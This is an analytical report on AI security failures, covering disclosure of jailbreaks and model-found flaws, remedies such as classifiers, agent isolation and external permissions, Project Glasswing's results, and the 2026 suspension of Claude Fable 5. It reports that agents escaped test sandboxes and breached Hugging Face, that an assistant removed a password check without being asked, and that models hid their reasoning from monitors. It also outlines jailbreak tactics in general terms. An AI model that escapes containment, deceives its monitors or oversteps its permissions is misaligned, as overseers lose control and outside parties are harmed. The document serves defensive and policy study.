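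The three readings are compatible, and acting on only one would leave a gap. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but the model might have behaved the same way if it found another opening. Retraining alone would leave the next test dependent on a model's good behaviour, which alignment tests can't guarantee. OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and surrounding software can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym tasks. This is reassuring for customers, but the result covers only one kind of task.

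### Two paths to harm

Nobody jailbroke the models that attacked Hugging Face, so making them harder to jailbreak would not have prevented the breach. A simple model with two sums shows why:

harm from misuse = attempts × chance of bypassing the safeguards × chance the attack succeeds × damage

harm from an untrustworthy model = tasks × chance it acts badly × chance nobody stops it × damage

Suppose that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to misuse a model, while honest customers give it 50 million tasks. The model acts badly in one task in a million, and each successful attack or unstopped failure costs $500,000. These numbers are invented.

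| | Starting point | Bypass rate halved | More capable model | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of bypass | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Chance the attack succeeds | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| **Harm from misuse** | **$10 million** | **$5 million** | **$20 million** | **$10 million** |
| Chance nobody stops the model | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| **Harm from an untrustworthy model** | **$5 million** | **$5 million** | **$10 million** | **$10 million** |
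| **Total** | **$15 million** | **$10 million** | **$30 million** | **$20 million** |

Halving the bypass rate halves the harm from misuse but leaves the second sum at $5 million, because honest customers don't try to get past the safeguards. Greater capability can raise both sums. A model that is better at hacking succeeds more often when a criminal uses it, and is also better at getting around the controls meant to stop it. In the last column, the developer has halved the bypass rate and could truthfully advertise better safeguards, yet total harm has risen from $15 million to $20 million.

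Each of the three cases affects a different part of the sums. The spies' deception of Claude falls under the bypass term in the first sum. An attacker who poisons training data raises the chance that the model acts badly in the second sum, without having to get past the finished model's filters. The Hugging Face breach belongs entirely to the second sum. Some measures reduce both sums, such as a monitor that blocks dangerous commands regardless of who or what prompted them.

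The sums give only average harm, but failures may come in clusters. Every copy of a poisoned model contains the same backdoor. OpenAI's agents passed their methods to one another, so hundreds of them misbehaved within a few days. A developer that plans only for average harm could be unprepared for so many failures at once.

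## Disclosure: whom to tell, how much and when

Anyone who finds a failure in a model has to decide whom to tell, how much to reveal and when to make it public. The standard practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure. Researchers and developers are now trying to adapt it to AI, where it suits some failures much better than others.

### The procedure in software

Suppose a researcher finds an unchecked search box, like the web shop's, in a program that many shops use. Coordinated disclosure then has four steps:

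1. The researcher privately gives the program's maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. Both sides keep it secret for an agreed period, the embargo, which traditionally lasts up to a few months.
3. The maker writes a patch and sends it to the shops.
4. The researcher and the maker publish the flaw, usually with a CVE number, so that shops know they need the patch.

Publishing at once would help attackers before the shops could protect themselves. But if the researcher promised to stay silent forever, the maker would have little reason to hurry. When a maker doesn't respond, or several makers share a flaw, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports and arranged fixes since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the system a hard-won compromise, because makers get time to respond but cannot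 suppress a finding indefinitely.

The procedure assumes that the flaw has one owner or a few known ones, that the owner can produce a working fix, and that secrecy protects people until the fix is ready because attackers are unlikely to find the flaw themselves.

### Jailbreaks with many owners

A jailbreak can violate the first assumption, because one method may work on several companies' models. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes an early attempt to coordinate disclosure in such a case. One jailbreak worked on eight companies' products and the other on seven, with almost the same wording each time. The centre notified five developers on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its note on 25 April. X had 17 days to respond, compared with 50 for the first five.

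The note reports that various companies had changed their services, but it includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its model's protection. The centre's status list marks DeepSeek as unaffected by one of the jailbreaks, although the main text names it among the affected companies. The list gives the status of the other developers as "unknown". Customers could not tell from the note which models were still vulnerable, which is the main information an ordinary security notice should include.

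When an application is built on somebody else's model, there is another owner to notify. When the hidden instruction made the payments company's coding assistant leak code, the assistant's developer, the company and the library's maintainers each controlled part of the fix, so all three needed to know. An outsider may not know which model an application uses. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) therefore recommend in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that application makers either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers whose model they use.

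### What companies agree to hear about

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies. About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. The table shows how many times policies accepted or excluded some common types of problem.

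| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of problems that hurt them or their other customers. They are much less willing to accept reports that a user got a bad answer in their own conversation. These findings rest on small counts, though, and a policy that doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may still cover them. For example, the coding company Cursor has fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code, although its policy doesn't mention such vulnerabilities.

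According to Piao and colleagues, Google justifies its policy of excluding jailbreaks by arguing that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues as "content-related" problems. Google does pay for attacks that alter a victim's account or steal a model's parameters. A prompt injection that does either should therefore still earn a reward, because Google judges attacks by their result rather than their method.

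The "own session" argument is reasonable for a user who tricks a chatbot into swearing. It fails when the answer helps someone build a weapon, because the victims are outside the conversation. Jailbreaks are hard to fix completely, which is a good reason not to pay for every new prompt but doesn't justify having no private channel for serious cases. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, the thumbs-down button gave no acknowledgement, and neither that button nor the legal complaint form had a place to describe a jailbreak method.

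A report sent to a company's safety address may not get a substantive reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, because a written record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains this case.

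### Agreements that never expire

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that unlock help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into the programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their findings to the company, which grades them by an unpublished standard. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are resolved. OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

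Unlike an embargo, these agreements have no end date. They also leave it unclear whether the researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Yet Anthropic's general disclosure policy asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each one.

Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, and grades the jailbreaks on a draft severity scale. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but researchers receive no payment. They may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, not to the severity of the risk. But instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. That is a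 good reason to keep the instructions secret for longer, though it doesn't justify hiding that a jailbreak existed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers. Both authors work on jailbreaks and would benefit from such terms, but the proposal is close to what software companies have accepted for decades.

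The value of secrecy also depends on how easily others could find a similar jailbreak. In its July 2026 tests, FAR.AI easily found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 but found none for Fable 5. Hiding one Grok jailbreak for months would have protected very little, but hiding one for Fable 5 could have been worthwhile. An embargo achieves even less for an open model, because the developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded.

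Few jailbreaks are fixed for good, so an embargo should end on a set date rather than wait for a complete fix. The published notice could then name the affected models, describe the class of attack and report how well it worked when testers tried it again, but leave out the prompt.

### Software flaws that a model finds

When a model finds a flaw in someone else's program, the old disclosure procedure mostly fits. The program has an owner who can usually patch it, and the report should go to the owner even if the model's developer made the discovery. The number of reports and how fast they arrive do change.

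Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out how the company handles flaws its models find in open-source programs, and in closed ones it has permission to examine. It currently gives maintainers 90 days before publication. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the targets are much shorter:

| Situation | Anthropic's target |
|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | Publish after 30 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner |
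| Any other flaw | Publish after 45 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner |
| Attackers already exploit the flaw | Publish after 7 days |
| Maintainer doesn't reply | Refer the flaw to an outside coordinator after 15 days |
| Patch is available | Usually wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details |

If Anthropic reported a critical flaw on 4 January 2027 and heard nothing from the maintainer, it would take the flaw to a coordinator on 19 January and publish it on 3 February. Under the old deadline, it would have published on 4 April. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or 7 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

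A shorter deadline makes sense if other people's models are likely to find the same flaw soon, because secrecy then protects users for less time. But maintainers don't necessarily work faster just because models do. Anthropic therefore says a human researcher will generally confirm each finding and that it will suggest a patch where it can. It also promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports, except for flaws under active attack.

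Other people's reports may be less carefully prepared. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* describes how AI-generated reports have strained the industry and led the Internet Bug Bounty, a global programme, to pause for a time. Google cut its standard rewards for flaws in Chrome because AI makes it easy to write detailed reports of little value. It now wants short, reproducible reports with proof that the flaw is real.

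The 30-day wait after a patch may also protect users less than it once did. The Firefox test with GLM-5.3 showed that a model can work out an exploit from the patch itself. Holding back the technical details still helps against less capable attackers, but users need to install the patch quickly.

### Evidence of a new ability

If a model becomes able to break into well-defended networks, those who defend likely targets and the governments that help them prepare need to know, because there is no single program to patch and no owner to notify. They need to know which kinds of system are at risk, how much an attack costs and how soon attackers might have similar models. UK AISI's published results for the Zero Energy network included some of this information, such as the success rate and the test conditions. A full record of the attack would add little for most defenders and could teach attackers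 the method.

An embargo on such a finding has no natural end, since the model's developer can't fix the ability the way a maintainer fixes a bug. Advance notice is useful mainly because it gives defenders time before open models catch up. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised selected government partners earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities. Earlier access would let these partners prepare and check the company's claims. But a hospital or small shipping line outside the group would depend on them to pass on the warning.

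Before raising an alarm, a developer should check whether a model's reported ability is new. When Anthropic investigated a report about Fable 5, it found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. The flaws still had to be disclosed to the software's owners, but the report was not evidence of a new ability.

The baseline for such comparisons can go out of date. Google's (2023) bounty programme criteria excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as finding a flaw in open-source software, which existing scanners could do. Today's best models find flaws that those scanners miss, so the same example could now describe a serious new ability.

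### When only the developer can check

The payments company could report that its coding assistant removed a password check, but it would have trouble showing that this was more than an isolated mistake. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) illustrate this difficulty using the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects a filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report describing an easy way to get past the filter is useful. Some failures are serious enough that even one matters, but Cattell and colleagues see no general rule for identifying them.

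An outsider could rerun the login-page task many times to measure how often the check disappears. But the developer of a closed model can change the model without customers noticing, so an outsider who fails to reproduce the behaviour may just be testing a different version. The developer can test the original version and search its records of other customers' sessions. However, it can also dismiss a valid report by claiming an acceptable error rate that nobody else can verify. Cattell and colleagues warn of this danger, and also of damning reports that reveal no real flaw.

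The victim of an attack sometimes can't identify the model involved. Hugging Face couldn't when it announced the July 2026 breach. A developer that traces an attack to its own model should tell the victim immediately. It should also tell regulators and the firms that use the model, because those firms can cut the model's permissions before anyone has retrained it.

An embargo is usually less justified here than for a software flaw, because if the model does harm without an attacker, secrecy mainly leaves its users exposed. A planted backdoor is an exception, because publishing its trigger would let anyone use it. The developer could warn users about the backdoor at once and keep the trigger secret.

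Publishing the exact scenarios can also spoil future tests, because the scenarios may end up in training data and later models may recognise them. If publication raised the share of tests that a model recognises from 50% to 90%, and the model behaved well in every test it recognised, it would look five times safer without having improved.

Testers can avoid much of this by publishing the model's version, the type and rate of misconduct and the test conditions, while keeping some scenarios private. They should withhold some of these from the developer too, since it could otherwise train the model to pass them. Regulators and independent testers need access to the private material, or nobody could check the published figures. UK AISI's decision to give METR its transcripts of the July incident is an early example of such access. Once testers stop using a scenario, they can publish it in full.

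### From flaw reports to FLARE-AI

Cattell and colleagues wanted a disclosure system that did not depend on finding an attacker. They proposed the word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. Developers would publish both in a model card, a document describing the model, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The assistant's removal of the password check would be a flaw if its card ruled out weakening security. But the definition gives developers a reason to write vague cards, because violations of a vague limit are hard to prove.

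The next proposal was *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors. Longpre and Appel summarise its recommendations in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would use a standard report that includes how often the bad output appears. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules and would extend bounties beyond security flaws. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected and set a delay before publication.

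*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the reporting part of this plan into practice. The researchers first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors. They then built a single form with the help of 49 experts from 32 organisations.

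A person using the form begins with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, in which case the system blocks the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Together, the answers sort the remaining reports into four types:

| Has it caused harm? | Could someone with bad intent use it? | Type of report |
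|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Security incident |
| Yes | No | Real-world incident |
| No | Yes | Vulnerability |
| No | No | Hazard |

The person then names the affected model and describes the problem. Only six fields are required, though a full report can have up to 30. Based on the answers, the software suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, CERT/CC for a security flaw, or a public database for harm that has already happened. The person can change the list, or download the report without sending it to anyone.

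According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports sent to CERT/CC enter the centre's existing platform for software flaws, where experts review them and, if warranted, contact the affected companies. The centre can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. The university expects FLARE-AI to become part of the reporting process for a proposed federal AI clearinghouse.

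So far, FLARE-AI is a demonstration. When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced its release on 1 July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and it can't make a developer respond.

The opening questions don't separate the three meanings of vulnerability. The theft of the payments company's code through a hidden instruction and the criminal's use of the assistant to break into the shipping lines would both count as security incidents, because each caused harm and involved an attacker. Yet a report of the theft should go to the assistant's developer, and a report of the break-ins should go chiefly to the firm that sells the shipping program. The automatic list of recipients is based on the affected AI model,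 so that firm might hear about the flaw only if CERT/CC or the person reporting it told the firm.

If the company caught the missing password check before releasing the new login page, no harm had yet occurred, and the problem could fall into either of two types. One employee might call the assistant's behaviour a hazard because nobody had manipulated it, while another might call it a vulnerability because a thief could have used the resulting gap. An expert may be able to work out what happened from later fields, but the initial sorting would differ. One more question could reduce the confusion by establishing whether the weakness is in the model's defences, in somebody else's software, or in what the model does when nobody is attacking it.

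## Remedies: what fixes each kind of problem

Whoever receives a report about a model must then choose a remedy, and a remedy that works for one kind of failure may do nothing for another. The table shows how three types of remedy apply to the payments company's coding assistant.

| Remedies | Target: a hidden instruction makes the assistant leak code | Attack tool: a criminal uses it against shipping lines | Untrustworthy model: it removes a password check unasked |
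|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks on the model: retraining on known attacks, filters, keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools, protecting the weights | Fewer attacks succeed, and those that do cause less damage | Misuse of this model gets harder, but the criminal can switch to another | Little effect, because nobody attacked and the request was harmless |
| Against misuse: vetted users, early access for defenders, patching, prosecution, export limits | Little effect, because the company is an honest customer and the attacker needs no account | Fewer criminals can use the model, and they find fewer flaws to exploit | Little effect, because the programmer is honest |
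| Against the model's own misconduct: narrower permissions, a human able to stop it, retraining and fresh audits, withholding it | Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked model can do | Withholding keeps the model from the criminal, but permissions don't help, because the criminal sets them | Less misconduct, and less damage from what remains |

A better request filter would still have let the login-page request through, since the programmer asked for nothing dangerous. A filter on answers could catch the missing check only if it were built to review code for security, and most are built to detect content such as malware and weapons recipes. Vetting would not have helped, because the programmer would have passed. If the developer retrained the assistant to refuse all work on exploits, the criminal could move to an open model with similar abilities.

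### Filters and their false alarms

Anthropic's early filters judged requests and answers separately. Attackers exploited this by breaking a request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces, or by getting the model to reply in code words that meant nothing without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. It saves money by using a less expensive detector to check the model's internal activity in every exchange and passing only about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier.

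The researchers, all at Anthropic, ran the new system silently on a month of real traffic. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for a version from 2025. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would still refuse 5,000 of them, and the refusal rate doesn't show how many of those came from honest users.

This system withstood 1,700 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, though testers did find one attack that unlocked most of the test questions. They found it in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts against the older system. If the new system were no better, they would have expected to find about four, with roughly a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. So the improvement is likely but not certain. Experts using automated tools also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version.

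UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long in one model as in another released six months earlier. Filters make attacks take more effort, which stops some attackers and delays others.

That benefit depends on what other developers do, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. Timm and colleagues argue that the weaker companies could catch up by adopting methods their rivals have already described publicly, such as separate filters on requests and answers and monitoring of the model's reasoning. Progress in one field doesn't necessarily spread to others. An expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields.

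False alarms also vary by field. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still could not use the model for much of their work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures.

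Overblocking gives a filter a safety margin. If the filter also blocks many harmless requests close to the dangerous ones, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past it unlocks something harmless. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The filter it added after the June 2026 export order against Fable 5 blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts more routine coding.

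### Keeping text away from tools, and weights away from thieves

Filters are less useful against prompt injection, because the action the attacker wants may look ordinary. The payments company could instead divide the work between two agents. One would read the library's documentation and pass on only a version number or a choice from a fixed list. The second, with access to the private code, would do the programming. A hidden instruction in the documentation could then reach only the first agent, which would have no access to the code and no way to send messages.

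The arrangement stops working when the programming agent needs a full explanation from the documentation, because free text can contain an instruction. The company then has to fall back on Rescorla's advice to assume that the agent will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do.

Protecting the weights is closer to ordinary security work, such as restricting which staff can access the file and watching for large outbound transfers. Developers publish little evidence of how well this works. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of a recent model to allow for more security. Protecting the weights doesn't stop a rival from using the model's answers to copy it, and it doesn't help if the weights are already public.

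### Checking the user instead of the request

A request to a model doesn't show whether a bank has agreed to be attacked, but the developer can check who sent it. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals work without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, planning a broad release but at first limiting the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

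An identity check might have stopped the spies who told Claude in 2025 that they worked for security firms. It would not stop a thief who uses a real professional's stolen account, or a professional who turns to crime. It also excludes honest people who can't easily prove what they do, such as a volunteer who maintains an open-source software library.

### What Project Glasswing has achieved

The largest trial of restricted access is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model not available to the public, so they could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. In June, it offered access to about 150 more organisations if they met its security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

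Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't see how many of these flaws the partners have repaired, but Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it finds in open-source software.

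| Open-source findings as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers have therefore patched about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them. The security company VulnCheck gives a much lower figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them added since September, and calls this a staggering failure.

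KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains the gap. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which a patch has appeared, even if the maintainer never replied. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) recorded 421 patches on the same dashboard in September, so about 200 more had appeared by November. The claim that repairs have stalled looks weak by this count, and the ledger seems to be out of date. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it has a reason to present a rival source as unreliable.

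Its complaint about the burden on maintainers is better founded. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. It also counts duplicates, and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, as correct.

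Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that scan their own code have an easier time because the people who receive the findings can also fix the code. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available.

None of this shows whether Glasswing has prevented attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and infers that the danger was exaggerated. But timely patching could also explain the low number. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare these flaws with similar ones that nobody had reported early.

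### Patching, prosecution and export limits

A patch protects the shipping lines against every model, including open ones and those that criminals have stolen, so it is the most durable remedy for misuse. But it has to reach users quickly, as the Firefox test showed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy wants open-source projects to repair and release faster for the same reason. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and users then still had to install the update.

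More people doing repairs would help. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes one such effort by a software company. Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs. These can stop or expose an intruder who has found a flaw nobody else knows about.

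Developers of open models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI tested this in October 2026 on open models that work with proteins. Leaving the material out removed the dangerous abilities without much harm to the others, but a user who trains the model further may be able to restore the dangerous ones.

Prosecution can deter criminals whom the police can identify and reach, but it does little to deter a state-sponsored group like the one that used Claude Code in 2025. Export limits are weak because nationality is a poor guide to intent. They do nothing about criminals at home, and they take the model away from honest defenders abroad.

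### Permissions and an emergency brake

A model can be untrustworthy even if its users pass every check, so the company has to restrict the model itself. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed a general scheme for this in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026). He argues that companies should treat open and closed models as they treat powerful employees, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control. Pistillo and colleagues had already proposed much the same for government agencies.

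Nadella mainly requires the controls to be outside the model, where it can't alter them. Other software determines what the model may read and do, and every important action leaves a record that the model can't change. No model verifies its own work. An authorised person can pause or shut down the model in the middle of a task.

At the payments company, the assistant could suggest changes to the login page but not publish them. A separate program would try to log in without a password and reject any version that let it in. This would catch the missing check whatever had caused it, but not a weakness that nobody had thought to test for.

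Nadella also warns against relying on models to watch other models, since a company could end up with "nested black boxes". He wants developers to keep a model's reasoning readable, but concedes that the reasoning may not be faithful. The concession matters because Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for their monitors. Microsoft would profit from this approach because it sells much of the software that would surround the models, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes that software.

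Controls outside the model can fail too. OpenAI's agents escaped through ordinary software vulnerabilities in the download service, and a model that is good at finding such flaws is hard to contain with software.

Having a way to stop a test also helps only if somebody uses it. UK AISI's staff stopped their July test quickly, whereas OpenAI let its own continue after an alert. Developers have published little about how they would respond to an escape. According to the design company ZURB, the group Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers' published containment plans, and OpenAI's scored highest, with 3 out of 5.

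### Retraining, then auditing again

Changing what a model tends to do requires retraining, because permissions only limit what it can do. The developer could train the assistant on tasks where the fastest solution removes a safeguard, and reward it for keeping the safeguard and reporting that it missed the speed target. The next audit should use different safeguards, such as encryption or a limit on login attempts. If it used password checks again, a good score might only mean that the model had learned to leave password checks alone.

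Training can also make the problem worse if it rewards cheating, as OpenAI's sometimes did. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said developers still have no reliable way to align models, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

### Withholding the model

If the other remedies are too weak, the developer can hold back the model. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI briefly slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also took a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a sign that the model was misaligned. By early September, OpenAI said it would release Astra soon.

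In November, Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to limit such models to internal use or stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Because the sources are anonymous, it is hard to know how many of their colleagues agree.

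OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility begins in training and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. In the replies Mills reports, neither company named a test result that would make it slow down or hold back.

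Anthropic is right about internal use. Withholding a model from the public keeps it from criminals unless they steal it, but an untrustworthy model can do harm without a criminal's help. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an Anthropic model with no planned release that staff used heavily for coding, for producing data and as an agent. Such a model may have access to the developer's own code, and the data it produces may help train later models.

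To remove the danger, a developer would also have to withhold the model from its own staff, or at least from tasks where it can do serious harm. Both companies paused some tests in the summer of 2026 after models had broken out, which was a small step in this direction (Fortune, 2026). Even a ban on internal use comes too late to prevent failures during training, such as when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May.

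Stopping earlier also has drawbacks. Safety researchers would have no such model to study, and defenders could not use it to find flaws. The researcher quoted by Fortune said that companies keep building partly because they worry about less responsible competitors. If a competitor trained a similar model, the developer's restraint would not protect people from that one.

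## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withhold Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. It was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. The order followed a report of a jailbreak, which is an attack on the model itself, but officials feared that attackers could then use the model as an attack tool. Much of the dispute was about whether the jailbreak had unlocked anything dangerous.

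### From launch to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as are the later 5.2 versions. Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that government officials had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says only that they did not object.

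At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence. Without one, Anthropic could no longer export either model or give any foreign national access to it. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

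Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter.

Lutnick set out the terms in a second letter, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

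### What officials and Amazon said

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The two accounts are compatible, since Lutnick could name a danger without presenting evidence for it.

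Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports a fuller account that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave on 13 June. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic has said that it considered the jailbreak too narrow to justify a recall. It is still unclear whether Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak at all or only refused to withdraw the model in the meantime.

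Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. In July he told Congress the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the government's model-testing centre.

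CAISI's opinion is known mainly through Anthropic, which stands to benefit from it. The company says that the centre's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought well of the original safeguards, whose failure had led to the order.

Amazon has confirmed almost nothing. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

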